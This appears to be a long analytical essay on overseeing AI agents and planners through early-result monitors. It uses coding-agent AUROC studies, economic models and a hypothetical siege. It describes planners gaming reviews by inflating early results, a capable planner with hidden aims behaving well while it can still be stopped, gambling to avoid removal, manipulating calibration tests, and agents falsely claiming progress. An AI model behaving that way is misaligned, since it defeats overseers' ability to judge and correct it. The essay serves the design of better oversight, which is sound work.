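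The twenty runs include ten failures and ten successes, which form 100 pairs of one failure and one success. In 81 pairs, the failure comes from the hard bug and the success from the easy one, so the predictor ranks them correctly. In 18 pairs, both runs are attempts at the same bug, so the predictor gives them equal scores, and each tie counts as half. In the last pair, the failure comes from the easy bug and the success from the hard one, so the predictor ranks them incorrectly. Its AUROC is therefore (81 + 9)/100 = 0.90. But its AUROC for either bug alone is 0.5, so it is useless for deciding whether to stop a particular attempt.

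The general relation is:

overall AUROC = w × same-task AUROC + (1 − w) × different-task AUROC

Here w is the share of pairs in which both runs are attempts by the same model at the same task. It is 18% in the Django example but shrinks as the number of tasks grows. In one set of 500 tasks with ten attempts each, w was about 0.07%. If a predictor on that set went from guessing to perfect within each task but did not improve between tasks, its overall AUROC would rise by about 0.0003.

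Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues applied this split to about 164,000 recorded runs, most of them on coding tasks. The table gives their results for 80,036 attempts by three older Llama models. The prediction in the first row uses only the failure rate of the same model's other attempts at the task. The other predictions use only what the agent had done after a given number of turns, where a turn is one action and its result.

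| What the predictor sees | Overall AUROC | Same-task AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| The task's failure rate, and nothing of the run | 0.945 | 0.500 |
| The first 2 turns | 0.644 | 0.517 |
| The first 5 turns | 0.686 | 0.543 |
| The first 10 turns | 0.722 | 0.599 |
| The first 20 turns | 0.746 | 0.653 |

The run does contain evidence about its outcome, but the evidence arrives slowly, as in the late-payoff model. With a newer and stronger coding model, same-task AUROC stayed between 0.49 and 0.50 from two turns to twenty. Looking inside the model didn't help much either. For two models whose internal activations the researchers could read, simple linear predictors built on those activations averaged 0.51, though a more elaborate predictor might do better.

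The outcomes of stronger models seem to be harder to predict from partial runs. Among 17 models, the same-task AUROC was 0.83 for the weakest and 0.44 and 0.49 for the two strongest. That would be a problem for an overseer whose planner is more capable than it is. However, the estimates are rough because the set contained only 1,000 same-task pairs, or about sixty per model. In *Last Step Matters*, the model with the highest success rate was also the easiest to predict halfway through its runs, with an AUROC of 0.67, although that figure mixes tasks of different difficulty.

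A same-task AUROC near 0.5 may also arise because the predictor can't recognise signs of failure in the early steps, or because the outcome isn't settled yet. For example, two attempts at a bug might be equally promising after five turns and then end differently because one agent happened to open the right file on turn thirty. A better predictor would help only in the first case, and the AUROC doesn't show which case applies.

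In the port campaign, the siege corresponds to the task. The command's 60% prior already includes what it knew on the first day about the siege's difficulty. To judge its plan, the command needs early results that separate good plans from bad ones in this siege. Same-task AUROC measures this kind of separation, while overall AUROC also gives a predictor credit for using task difficulty that was known before the run began.

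### The accuracy a monitor needs before stopping pays

To test whether early stopping is worthwhile, Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues replayed recorded runs under a fixed budget of tokens, the pieces of text a model reads and writes, which determine its cost. A policy chose a task, drew one of its recorded attempts at random, spent the tokens that attempt had used, and received the result. The aim was to solve as many different tasks as possible before the budget ran out.

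Choosing tasks well made a large difference. With two million tokens, a policy that favoured tasks that needed few tokens and had a high estimated chance of success solved 162, while one that took the tasks in turn solved 53. A policy that was given every true success rate solved 173.

Stopping runs early made almost no difference to the number of tasks solved when the policy already chose its tasks well. The researchers tested this on another model's runs by giving the policy a monitor that could end a run after five turns. On average, the monitor lowered the number of tasks solved by between 0.6 and 4.2, depending on the budget, and none of these differences was statistically distinguishable from zero. The policy did worst when it relied on stopping alone, solving 17 to 49 fewer tasks than when it chose tasks well.

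They then simulated monitors of different accuracy. Adding a monitor helped only when its same-task AUROC was at least about 0.84 with a budget of ten million tokens, or about 0.93 with five million. Real monitors at that stage scored 0.50 to 0.55. A monitor that made most of its mistakes on hard tasks needed 0.90 or more. On another set of runs, even a perfect monitor didn't help at budgets of two to ten million tokens, though it did at 25 million. That may be because a policy with a small budget picks tasks that nearly always succeed, so there are few failing runs to stop.

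In the port model, these differences in accuracy have a large effect on the command's confidence. Suppose the command starts 60% sure of its plan and then sees a result typical of a bad plan. Its confidence falls to 59.6% if the AUROC is 0.55, to 36% if it is 0.84, and to about 15% if it is 0.93. If the command knows what path a good plan would take, its monthly results reach an AUROC of 0.84 after two months. If it has only a good forecast from the planner, they take four months to reach 0.84 and never reach 0.93. Without the forecast, they never reach 0.84.

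The thresholds of 0.84 and 0.93 don't apply to the port, though. Stopping a coding run frees tokens for another task, and stopping wrongly loses one solved bug. The command has no other sieges waiting, and stopping wrongly could lose the port, while stopping correctly could save the relief force. Its threshold depends on those stakes and could be higher or lower.

### Results that favour early prediction

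Other studies are more optimistic about early prediction, though their predictors may have learned to recognise only hard tasks, rather than failing runs. *EarlyEval* (Shi, Sun and colleagues, 2026) aims to make testing agents cheaper. It describes a 45-step run in which the agent made its only change to the program at step 23 and then only ran checks. An observer with the correct answer could have stopped the run at step 23. The system trains one predictor of success and one of failure on other agents' runs, and ends a new run as soon as either predictor's confidence is high enough.

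On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems, EarlyEval stopped about 35% of runs early, predicted the outcome correctly in 95% of those, and saved 26% of all steps. Across three benchmarks, it saved 13% to 26% of steps, with 89% to 97% accuracy.

These tests held out the agent but not the task. When EarlyEval predicted the outcome of a new agent's attempt at a bug, it had already learned from other agents' attempts at the same bug, so it could have learned which bugs are hard. Removing the task's description from the data made little difference, but the files an agent opens would also identify the task.

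Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues retested the system on another collection, with new tasks and several attempts at each. Its overall AUROC was as high as 0.72 before the agent had done anything, but its same-task AUROC was exactly 0.5. The same-task figure stayed between 0.45 and 0.52 over the first five steps and was still below 0.58 at the end of the run.

The retest used different tasks, so it doesn't prove that EarlyEval's original results came entirely from task difficulty. When Shi and colleagues removed the measures of agent behaviour, the system stopped 23% of runs instead of 35%, which suggests that behaviour mattered. They wanted to rank agents with less computation, and it does little harm to that purpose if some of the accuracy comes from difficulty. On SWE-bench Verified, the shortened runs ranked sixteen agents in almost the same order as the full runs. The 95% figure is less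 reassuring for an overseer who wants to know whether a particular run is failing.

*Before the Rollout Ends* (Yao, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) avoids the problem by comparing unfinished runs of the same task. In its method, Contextual Early Reward, a language model writes a checklist for the task and scores each unfinished run against it. The checklist might include whether the agent reproduced the bug before changing the code, or whether it tested its change. The agent then finishes the highest-scoring run.

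| How the method picks one of eight runs | Nemotron 3 Ultra | Qwen 3.6 27B |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 58.6% solved | 64.5% solved |
| Best rival method, reading finished runs | 63.4% | 69.4% |
| Contextual Early Reward, up to 20 steps | 64.8% | 68.6% |
| Contextual Early Reward, up to 60 steps | 67.6% | 71.4% |
| With perfect knowledge of the results | 76.2% | 78.6% |

Differences in bug difficulty can't explain these gains, because all the candidates were attempts at the same bug. After twenty steps, the method had already closed about a third of the gap between random and perfect choice. Some of that improvement may come from the search itself, since the method also drops weak runs and starts new ones from the middle of strong ones.

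A separate experiment, which used the scores to train a small model, gives a more direct measure. The judge compared pairs of runs on the same task after at most 40 steps, and its preference matched the final results in 60.9% of 21,938 pairs with different outcomes, or a same-task AUROC of roughly 0.61. This is better than the five-turn monitors' results, but the judge saw much more of each run and the model was fairly weak. The checklists were also written by a stronger model that had access to the results of past attempts at the same tasks.

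Even a perfect judge would score well below 100% on this measure. Suppose one unfinished run has a 70% chance of success and another has a 40% chance. If exactly one succeeds, it will be the first only 78% of the time. The 60.9% therefore understates how well the judge recognises promising runs.

Yao and colleagues also noticed that their coding agents often corrected small mistakes but rarely gave up a wrong idea about a bug's cause. They think this is why early prediction works at all. The web-search agents constantly abandoned their ideas, and their early confidence was of little use for predicting outcomes. A planner that revises its plan as it learns may therefore be harder to judge early than one that doesn't, even though it is the better planner.

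Waiting longer before judging a run also seems to help. According to Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues, *Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart* (Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that restarts coding runs that look unpromising. The system was trained partly on pairs of successful and failed attempts at the same task, and it flagged no runs in the first twenty steps. It reduced token use by 15% to 20% while wrongly flagging 5% of good runs.

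### When an accurate critic lowers success

Accurate predictions can still do harm if the overseer acts on them badly. Vasudev and colleagues studied this in *Accurate Failure Prediction in Agents Does Not Imply Effective Failure Prevention* (2026). As Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues summarise it, a critic that predicted failure well on recorded runs could lower the success rate when it intervened in live ones, because it disrupted runs that would otherwise have succeeded.

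A critic that catches most failing runs can still lower the success rate, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose 70 of 100 runs would succeed if left alone, and the critic correctly flags 24 of the 30 failing runs but wrongly flags 14 of the good ones. If interrupting the flagged runs rescues one in six of the failing ones and ruins half of the good ones, it adds 4 successes and loses 7, so the success rate falls from 70% to 67%. To decide whether to intervene, the overseer would need to know how often an interruption rescues a failing run and how often it ruins a good one, and a critic's AUROC doesn't measure either rate.

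*Last Step Matters* compared two ways of acting on low confidence. One made the agent stop and replan whenever its confidence fell below 80%. The other let the agent finish, then restarted it from scratch if its final confidence was below 90%, with a warning that its previous answer was probably wrong. For a similar number of steps, restarting produced more correct answers on all three question sets with both models tested. Agents that were already changing direction on their own apparently gained little from being told to. The command can't use the better method, because it can't restart the siege after losing the port.

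### From agent runs to a siege

The agents' runs lasted minutes or hours, while the campaign lasts a year. This could make early prediction easier for the command, because the relief force will have made thousands of decisions by its first monthly review. That review may resemble the later turns of a coding run more than the first five. But a planner with eleven months left also has more time to recover from mistakes or make new ones, which could make prediction harder.

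A more serious difference is that the command can attempt its siege only once. If a vendor offers the command a monitor that scored an AUROC of 0.9 across a thousand different campaigns, it should ask how well the monitor predicted outcomes when the same planner fought the same simulated campaign many times.

The agents also faced almost no opposition. A few tasks in *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0* had opponents, including a very strong chess engine, but none tried to mislead the person watching the score, as the besiegers might.

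Finally, the verifier in that benchmark had hidden tests based on known solutions. After 30 minutes, it could run them on a half-finished program to measure how much of it worked. The command's monthly figure for ground held is a much weaker measure, because nobody knows the right way to relieve the port and the command therefore can't test how much of the job is done.

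## Planners that know they are judged on early results

A planner that knows the command reviews each month how much ground it holds can arrange to hold more on review day. It might send in the reserve brigade in the first month and keep the coast road, but then have no reserve in the tenth. The likelihood ratios used at the port didn't account for this, because they came from records of sieges in which, as far as the staff knew, planners were trying to win the siege, not pass a review.

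### Borrowing from later results

Stein (1989), in *Efficient Capital Markets, Inefficient Firms*, models company managers who can do the same with profits. Investors use this year's profit to predict later ones. A manager can raise this year's profit by cutting spending that would have paid off later, such as the time staff spend with clients, and investors can't tell this from ordinary thrift. The first dollar she brings forward costs the firm only a normal rate of return, but each further dollar costs more because she has to give up better investments to get it.

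She cares about the firm's long-run profits but also about today's share price, perhaps because she will sell some of her shares or fears a takeover. She moves profit forward until

next year's loss per extra dollar today = (1 + r)/(1 − π) × (1 + π × a/r)

Here r is the discount rate, π is the share of her stock she will sell at today's price, and a is the weight investors give the latest profit when predicting future profits. With r at 10%, π at 20% and a at one half, she will give up $2.75 of next year's profit for the last dollar she adds to this year's. If she planned to sell no stock, she would stop at $1.10, which is best for the firm.

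The investors estimate how much profit a manager in her position would move forward and correct for it, so on average they value the firm properly. She still moves profit forward because they will make the same correction whether she does or not. If they expect her to have added $5 million and she has added nothing, they will mistake her honest figure for an inflated one and mark the firm down. Over time, reported profits aren't higher, because moving profit forward reduces the next year's profit by more than it adds to this year's.

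If every planner at the port uses up reserves to gain an extra ten kilometres in the first month, the command can subtract ten kilometres from each result. The review is as informative as before because the gap between good and bad plans hasn't changed, but every plan is worse. The command loses information only if planners differ in how much they add. If it couldn't see these differences and they were typically ten kilometres, the AUROC of the first month's result would fall from 0.76 to 0.69, even if the command knew the plan's path.

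The formula implies that the better a leading indicator predicts later results, the more a planner gains by inflating it. If a falls from one half to one tenth, the manager stops at $1.65 instead of $2.75. Stein suggests that this is why investors let young technology firms lose money for years. Likewise, a command that puts little weight on the first month gives its planner little reason to inflate that month's results.

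Direct evidence is hard to get, because accounts don't show the investments that managers decided not to make. *Motivating Innovation* (Manso, 2011) cites a 2005 survey in which most financial executives said they would pass up a worthwhile project to avoid missing the current quarter's profit forecast. Stein gives the example of Analog Devices, a semiconductor company that invested in young firms whose losses were left out of its own reported profit. After a 1985 change in accounting standards required it to include those losses, its yearly investment in such firms fell from $9.7 million in 1984 to $4.5 million in 1986. That drop fits the model, but the company kept increasing its spending on in-house research, which also reduced reported profit.

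The manager can raise early results at the expense of later ones only in ways that investors can't see. Similarly, a command that counts the reserve brigades as well as the villages would notice that the planner had used up reserves to produce its good month.

### When good and bad planners can produce the same success

In the original example, a good direct plan holds its ground in the first month 60% of the time and a bad one 40% of the time, so a good month raises the command's confidence from 60% to 69%. If planners with bad plans commit their reserves early and also hold their ground 60% of the time, the likelihood ratio becomes 0.6/0.6, or 1, so the command's confidence stays at 60% whether the force holds or loses ground.

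If only half of the planners with bad plans stage early successes, bad plans produce a good month 50% of the time overall, and seeing one raises the command's confidence to 64%. If all of them do it, bad plans produce a good month 80% of the time, and seeing one lowers the command's confidence to 53%. That couldn't last, because planners would stop staging successes once they saw that success lowered the command's confidence.

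So the command has to ask what a planner with a bad plan would have to give up to produce an early success. A planner can claim progress without giving up anything, and the agents in *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0* made such claims freely. Taking ground uses up reserves, but a desperate planner may be glad to commit them. An early success stays informative if a planner with a bad plan couldn't achieve it, or could do so only through a sacrifice the command can see.

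The problem is worse when the planner's aims are in doubt as well as its skill. An incompetent planner tries to hold the road and often fails, so its results reveal its incompetence. A capable planner with other aims can hold the road as well as one that shares the command's aims, and has good reason to do so while the command can still stop the campaign. The table divides the 40% chance of a bad plan between these two cases, with capable planners assumed to hold their ground in 60% of months and less capable ones in 40%.

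| Planner | At the start | After one good month | After six good months in a row |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capable and shares the command's aims | 60% | 65% | 78% |
| Less capable | 25% | 18% | 3% |
| Capable but has other aims | 15% | 16% | 19% |

After six good months, the command is almost sure that the planner is capable. It is also slightly more suspicious of the planner's aims, because the good results have almost ruled out incompetence, the innocent explanation for a bad plan. One in five capable planners has other aims at the start, and that share stays the same after any number of good months.

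A result can change that proportion only if it is more likely under one aim than the other. Suppose the planner secretly wants to destroy the besieging army and doesn't care about saving the port. Both aims require taking the river crossing, so the command learns nothing about the planner's aim when the force takes it. The aims call for different actions when the force has to choose between pursuing the enemy and feeding the garrison, which may not happen until the last month. A good beginning is therefore not a reason for the command to loosen its control over the end of the campaign.

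If a developer trains a planning system on how its campaigns look after a month, or a command keeps the planners whose campaigns look best at that point, it will end up with planners whose first months look good, even if none of them schemes.

### How the stopping rule selects plans

A review can also make a sincere planner choose a worse plan. A planner that wants only to relieve the port might have to choose between a yielding plan, which would succeed 80% of the time if the command left it alone, and a direct plan, which would succeed 60% of the time. But the command has announced that it will stop any campaign that loses ground in the first month, which happens to 70% of yielding plans and 40% of direct ones. If losing ground early is otherwise unrelated to final success, the yielding plan now relieves the port 0.3 × 0.8 = 24% of the time and the direct plan 0.6 × 0.6 = 36% of the time,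 so the planner should propose the direct plan.

The command would then see very few sound plans that lose ground early, and might conclude that sound plans don't.

Manso studies the same effect in pay and dismissal. In his model, an agent chooses in each of two periods between a conventional method, whose chance of success everyone knows, and a new one. The new method is less likely to work the first time, but if it does work, it is probably better than the conventional one. Suppose the conventional method works 50% of the time, and the new one works 45% of the time at first and 70% of the time after a success. Using the conventional method twice gives 1.00 successes on average. Starting with the new method and switching to the conventional one if it fails gives 0.45 + 0.45 × 0.7 + 0.55 × 0.5, or 1.04. An agent who will lose his job after one failure would still prefer the conventional method,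 because it is more likely to work the first time.

The cheapest contract that gets the agent to try the new method pays nothing for an early success by itself. It pays for success in the second period, including success after an early failure. When the new method is very likely to fail at first, the contract may even pay for the early failure, because failure then suggests that the agent tried it. In the model, the threat of dismissal discourages idleness but also pushes the agent towards the conventional method.

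The employer has to be bound by its promise to tolerate early losses. Manso proves that no series of one-period contracts does as well as the long-term contract, and that in some cases no such series gets the new method tried at all. If a planner expected its command to abandon the promise after one bad month, it would submit conventional plans.

Manso lists several studies that fit the theory, including a laboratory experiment in which pay that tolerated early failure and rewarded later success encouraged innovation. But the theory assumes that the employer knows how able the agent is. When a command doesn't know how able its planners are, tolerating early failure has the added drawback of keeping bad planners longer.

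### Gambling to avoid removal

A planner that expects removal has little left to lose, so it is more willing to take risks than one whose position is secure. Downs and Rocke (1994) analyse this problem in *Conflict, Agency, and Gambling for Resurrection* for heads of state who know more about a war than their citizens do. The citizens can't tell whether going to war was wise, so they have to judge the leader by the outcome. The threat of removal deters reckless wars, but it also makes a leader prolong a losing war that well-informed citizens would end, because he would lose office if he ended it. Citizens also sometimes remove a leader who made the best possible decision in a difficult case.

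Suppose the siege of the port has gone badly, and withdrawing now would save most of the force, for a result of −20. A night assault has a 10% chance of ending at +100 and a 90% chance of ending at −100, so its average result is −80. The command should withdraw. But if the command will get rid of the planner after either a withdrawal or a failed assault, the planner has no chance of surviving if it recommends withdrawal and a 10% chance if it recommends the assault.

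The command could remove the temptation by giving a planner that recommends withdrawal more than a 10% chance of another campaign. But this would weaken the deterrent against proposing rash plans. Downs and Rocke analyze this trade-off.

Goemans and Fey (2008), in *Risky but Rational*, show that leaders may gamble even when nobody is hiding anything. In their model, a leader stays in office if enough supporters approve of the outcome. He avoids risk when things are going well but seeks it when they are going badly, because then a somewhat better outcome greatly improves his chances of staying and a worse one hardly hurts them.

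Goemans and Fey use the example of Germany's decision on 9 January 1917 to begin unrestricted submarine warfare, which its leaders knew would probably bring the United States into the war. The German leaders expected to lose a long war, and feared a revolution if they made peace without gains to reward the population. British leaders expected to win, and could reward their own population by extending the vote. Goemans and Fey use the case to show that the mechanism can operate, not to test how often it does. Fear of revolution is also a stronger motive than fear of losing a contract.

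A late recovery is weaker evidence of a good plan when planners with bad plans gamble. Suppose the command's confidence in the plan has fallen to 30% when the force makes a spectacular advance. If good plans produce such an advance in 20% of months and bad ones in 5%, its confidence should rise to 63%. But if planners with bad plans have begun to gamble and now produce one in 15% of months, it should rise only to 36%.

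### Interim deadlines that the planner proposes

*Setting Interim Deadlines to Persuade* (Senkov, 2022) gives a reason to doubt that a planner is confident just because it offers to be judged at a halfway point. In the paper's model, a startup needs an investor to pay for a project with two stages, such as a prototype and then a finished product. While work on a stage continues, its chance of being completed is the same at every moment. The project is worth nothing if it isn't finished by a final date. The investor can stop paying whenever he likes, but sees only what the startup has agreed to show him. The startup wants the funding to continue for as long as possible.

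If the project looks promising enough, the startup promises only to report when the project is finished. If it looks less promising, the investor won't start funding it on those terms, so the startup also promises to reveal on a fixed date whether it has reached the first stage. The startup sets that date as late as it can while still getting the money.

The port campaign would fit this model if the force had to take the river crossing and then relieve the port, and each stage took six months on average. The force would have a 59% chance of doing both within the year. If the planner proposes the end of month eight as the deadline for the crossing, the force has a 26% chance of missing it. If it does miss it, its chance of relieving the port within the year is only 14%. The command would have wanted to know earlier, because a force that hasn't taken the crossing after five months already has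 only a 33% chance of relieving the port in time.

In Senkov's model, the startup and the investor begin with the same knowledge of the project's prospects, so the startup's offer of a deadline doesn't reveal a hidden weakness. The startup also can't lie about whether it has reached the first stage. Its advantage comes from choosing the date, which Senkov lets it do because he assumes many investors are competing for few startups. A command with only one capable planner may be in a similar position to those investors. It can still ask for an earlier date, and it should prefer a milestone that the campaign can't succeed without, since a planner gains less by faking that kind.

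### Forecasts that the planner wants to meet

A committed forecast reduces path uncertainty only if it is honest. The planner has a reason to promise too much before approval, but once approved it benefits from having promised too little. If it expects to gain ten kilometres in the first month but forecasts none, it will seem to have done ten kilometres better than expected. The command can correct for the usual amount of understatement, but then an honest planner looks worse than it is, like Stein's honest manager.

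A proper scoring rule scores forecasts so that a forecaster expects the best score when it states the probability it believes. The best known is the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. If the planner believes that the force has a 70% chance of holding the river crossing and says 70%, it expects a score of 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21. If it says 90%, it expects 0.7 × 0.1² + 0.3 × 0.9² = 0.25, and saying 50% would also give 0.25.

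This works only if the planner cares about its average score. Suppose the command continues the campaign only if the score on this forecast is below 0.05. The honest answer of 70% scores 0.09 or 0.49 and fails either way, while an answer of 100% passes 70% of the time, so the pass mark rewards overconfidence. A planner can also make its forecast come true in ways that harm the campaign, for example by sending troops to a village because it had predicted that the village would be captured.

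Scores also depend on which questions a planner answers. One that forecasts a 99% chance that the relief force will still exist next month expects a nearly perfect score of about 0.01. If it answers ten questions like that and gives 50% on one uncertain question, its average is only about 0.03. A vague forecast such as "resistance will stiffen" is even safer, because nobody can score it until someone decides what it meant.

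### Tests that an ignorant forecaster can pass

Overseers often check whether forecasts are calibrated, meaning that events forecast at 70% happen about 70% of the time. Calibration is easier to achieve than it sounds. Foster and Hart (2023) give the example of a place where it rains every other day. One forecaster correctly alternates between 100% and 0%, while another says 50% every day. Both are perfectly calibrated, but the first has a Brier score of 0 and the second has a score of 0.25.

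The second forecaster knows how often it rains, but Foster and Vohra proved in *Asymptotic Calibration* (1998) that a forecaster who knows nothing about the weather can also be calibrated in the long run, whatever the weather does. The forecaster has to choose some forecasts at random, and whatever determines the weather must not see those choices in advance. Some sequence of weather will defeat any method that doesn't use randomness. The guarantee holds even when the forecaster is predicting an opponent's behaviour, as *A Proof of Calibration Via Blackwell's Approachability Theorem* notes, so it would also hold against a hostile besieger.

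Such methods need a long record. Gupta and Ramdas (2022), in *Faster online calibration without randomization*, prove that their calibration error in general shrinks only in proportion to one over the square root of the number of forecasts, so cutting the error to a tenth takes a hundred times as many forecasts. With only twelve monthly forecasts, an ignorant planner would have little guarantee of appearing calibrated, but the command would also learn little from them.

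Some tests are easy to pass even in a year. *Manipulability of Future-Independent Tests* (Olszewski and Sandroni, 2008) describes one that compares the average forecast with how often the event happened. A forecaster can pass it by saying 50% on the first day. After that, he says 100% whenever his forecasts so far add up to less than the number of events, 0% whenever they add up to more, and 50% if they are equal. The two totals never differ by more than a half, so after twelve forecasts his average is within about four percentage points of the event's actual frequency. If he is forecasting rain and it rains every other day, starting on the first, he passes even though every forecast after the first is completely wrong.

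The main theorem covers a very broad class of better tests. It applies to any test that is unlikely to reject a forecaster who gives the true probabilities, whatever they are, and that uses only the events so far and the forecasts actually made along the way. For any such test, a forecaster who knows the test but nothing about the world can randomize his choice of theory so that he will probably pass, however events turn out and however long the record is.

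The theorem doesn't apply to a strict limit on the Brier score, but only because such a limit fails the first condition. If every outcome in a siege really had a 50% chance, the limit would reject a planner that correctly forecast 50% for each one.

The second condition fails if the forecaster must hand over a complete theory at the start, including what he would forecast after events that may never happen. Olszewski and Sandroni (2009), in *A nonmanipulable test*, construct a test that an ignorant forecaster can't reliably pass. For twelve months with two possible results each, a complete theory contains 4,095 forecasts, such as the chance of holding ground in month six after losing it in months two and three. No human planner would write them all down, but a computer could, and the command could score them without reading them. Even a few contingent forecasts would help the command, because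 they stop the planner from explaining each setback after the fact.

The theorem also assumes that the tester knows nothing about how the world behaves. Olszewski and Sandroni point out that a tester who knew the events were independent draws with a fixed probability could work out that probability from the data alone. A command knows a good deal about sieges, for example that unfed garrisons surrender. Committed forecasts can therefore still be useful, but before the command treats a passed test as proof of knowledge, it should ask how well someone who knew nothing could have done.

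### Rival forecasts and fixed questions

The most direct way to test whether a planner is informed is to have a rival forecast the same events. If the planner gave the events that happened a combined probability of 2% and the rival gave them 0.2%, the likelihood ratio favours the planner by ten to one. An ignorant planner has no sure way to match an informed rival whose forecasts it hasn't seen. Against a rival that always says 50%, a planner that correctly gives each event an 80% chance typically reaches a ratio of about 10 after twelve independent forecasts. That would raise the command's belief that the planner is the better forecaster from 50% to 91%. But if both are ignorant, the comparison only identifies the luckier one.

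As an easier alternative to using a rival, the staff might forecast each event at its historical rate and compare the Brier score of this baseline with the planner's. A planner that gives 80% in the example above expects a score of 0.16, which is 36% lower than the 0.25 for a baseline of 50%. When the planner gives a 99% chance that the force will still exist next month, it gets no credit because the baseline is also 99%.

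Before execution begins, someone other than the planner should choose the questions and decide how to settle them. The staff can then pick events that bad plans often fail to bring about and that the planner can't easily force by committing reserves. They might also wait until the forecasts are in and then choose at random which ones will count, so that the planner gains less by steering the campaign towards any one of them.

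A planner can foresee how a bad plan will begin, just as it can with a good one. A good forecasting record therefore supports the plan only to the extent that the planner sincerely forecasts a good ending.

### What a revised forecast says about competence

Revising a forecast can be a sign of ability, as Li (2007) shows in *Changing One's Mind when the Facts Change*, though an overseer may read it as an admission of error. In her model, an expert who is either smart or mediocre reports twice on whether a project is good, with better information the second time. A smart expert's first opinion is often right, so a mediocre expert who contradicts his first report risks revealing that he is mediocre. He may therefore repeat that report even when his later, better evidence contradicts it.

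Suppose a smart expert's first opinion is right 70% of the time and his later opinion 90% of the time, so the two conflict 34% of the time. A mediocre expert's first opinion is a guess, so his two opinions conflict 50% of the time. If both experts report honestly, a change of mind is more likely to come from a mediocre expert, and seeing one lowers the overseer's belief that the expert is smart from 60% to 50%. But if the mediocre expert hides 60% of his conflicts, he changes his report only 20% of the time, compared with 34% for the smart expert. A change of mind then raises the overseer's belief from 60% to 72%.

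Li finds that changing a report counts in an expert's favour when a reputation for high accuracy brings a disproportionate reward, as it may in wars and financial crises. A mediocre expert then sticks to his first report, gambling that it was right. When the reward rises in proportion to reputation, consistency remains the better sign of ability. In either case, a lot of useful information can be wasted. In one of her examples, only one expert in a thousand is smart, yet a mediocre expert whose second opinion is 90% accurate ignores it about half the time in favour of a first opinion that was a pure guess.

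If mediocre experts' information improves faster than smart ones', and smart experts' first opinions are good enough, both kinds repeat their first report, so the second adds nothing. In that case, Li recommends asking only once, at the end. When the decision needs very precise information, she recommends asking both times and recording the first answer when the expert gives it. Asking for both at the end doesn't work, because the expert can change his first opinion to match his second. The command should therefore keep every dated version of a forecast.

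A sincere forecaster's next revision should be zero on average, so a planner that lowers its forecast every month may have started too high on purpose. But an honest forecast can drift down for a long time. In the two-stage campaign, if the force still hasn't taken the crossing, the chance of relieving the port falls from 59% at the start to 44% after three months and 26% after six. It jumps as soon as the force takes the crossing. The command can tell honest drift from dishonest drift more easily by asking the planner each month what it will forecast next month if nothing happens.

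## When to wait and when to intervene

A command may be right to continue a plan it has good reason to doubt, because stopping also does harm. By the sixth month the relief force is deep in hostile country and has used much of its fuel. Suppose withdrawing then is worth −30, on the scale where relieving the port is +100, losing it is −100 and never starting is 0. That −30 is the plan's salvage value at six months, meaning what the overseer has left if it stops the plan then.

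### The belief at which stopping pays

If p is the command's probability that the plan is good, the expected result of continuing is

100p − 100(1 − p) = 200p − 100

This is better than −30 whenever p is above 0.35. The command should therefore continue with a plan that will probably fail, as long as it gives the plan more than a 35% chance. In general:

threshold = (salvage value − result of a bad plan) / (result of a good plan − result of a bad plan)

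The command began with a 60% belief that the plan was good, or odds of 1.5. Stopping becomes the better choice when that belief falls below 35%, or odds of 0.54, so the results must be about 2.8 times likelier under a bad plan than under a good one. If the command knows that a good plan would be direct, two lost months lower its belief to 40% and a third lowers it to 31%. If the plan might instead be a yielding one that gives up ground for three months, the belief doesn't fall below 35% until the fifth lost month in a row, when it reaches 28%.

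A report has value for this decision only if some possible result would change what the command does. One month's ground report moves the belief to either 50% or 69%. Both are above the 35% threshold for continuing, so the command continues either way and the report has no value on its own.

Suppose a better report comes out favourable for 80% of good plans and 20% of bad ones. An unfavourable one lowers the belief to 27%, and the command withdraws. It does this rightly in 32% of campaigns (0.4 × 0.8), saving 70 each time, and wrongly in 12% (0.6 × 0.2), losing 130 each time. The report is worth

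0.32 × 70 − 0.12 × 130 = 6.8

Knowing the plan's quality for certain would be worth 28. An imperfect report loses much of its value because acting on it stops some good campaigns by mistake. For the same reason, the coding-agent monitors had to be very accurate before stopping runs was worthwhile.

### Better evidence, less to save

Three months later the command will know more, but withdrawing will save less. If withdrawing at nine months yields −60, the threshold falls to 0.20, and the evidence against the plan must reach a ratio of 6 to justify withdrawing. The 80/20 report has a ratio of only 4, so by then it would not change the decision.

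The table assumes that salvage value falls steadily at first and then faster. Its last two columns give the value of a single review that uses all the results so far. In the first, evidence arrives evenly, as it does at the port when the command knows the plan's path. In the second, the year's total evidence is the same, but most of it arrives late (k = 2 in the late-payoff model).

| Month of review | Stopping leaves | Continue if belief is above | Ratio needed to stop | Value of review, even evidence | Value of review, late evidence |
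|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | −10 | 0.45 | 1.8 | 17.7 | 0.0 |
| 6 | −30 | 0.35 | 2.8 | 18.2 | 0.5 |
| 9 | −60 | 0.20 | 6.0 | 11.3 | 3.9 |
| 11 | −90 | 0.05 | 28.5 | 2.5 | 1.8 |

When evidence arrives late, the best of these review dates moves from the sixth month to the ninth, and the maximum value of a single review falls from 18.2 to 3.9. A command in that position would gain more from a plan that loses less when abandoned than from interpreting its reports more cleverly. If stopping at nine months yielded −30 instead of −60, the late-evidence review would be worth about 11.

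### Two reviews

Suppose the command gets the 80/20 report at six months and a better one at nine months, favourable for 90% of good plans and 10% of bad ones. It can find its best policy by backward induction, which means working out the last decision first. If it stops at nine months on an unfavourable report and otherwise continues, its expected result, given a belief of p beforehand, is

p × (0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 60) − (1 − p) × (0.1 × 100 + 0.9 × 60) = 148p − 64

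At six months it compares this with the −30 it would get by withdrawing. Waiting is better whenever p is above 0.23, compared with 0.35 without the prospect of a second review.

An unfavourable first report leaves the command's belief in the plan at 27%. The command should withdraw if no further review is due, but wait if one is, because waiting has an expected value of −24, compared with −30 for withdrawing. A second unfavourable report lowers the belief to 4%, and the command stops, while a favourable one raises it to 77%. After a favourable first report the belief is 86%, and even an unfavourable second report would leave it at 40%, well above the 20% the command needs by then to continue.

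The first report never stops the campaign by itself, but it is still useful. The campaign is worth 20 without reviews, 24.8 with only the second and 29.6 with both, because the command uses the first report to decide whether to act on the second.

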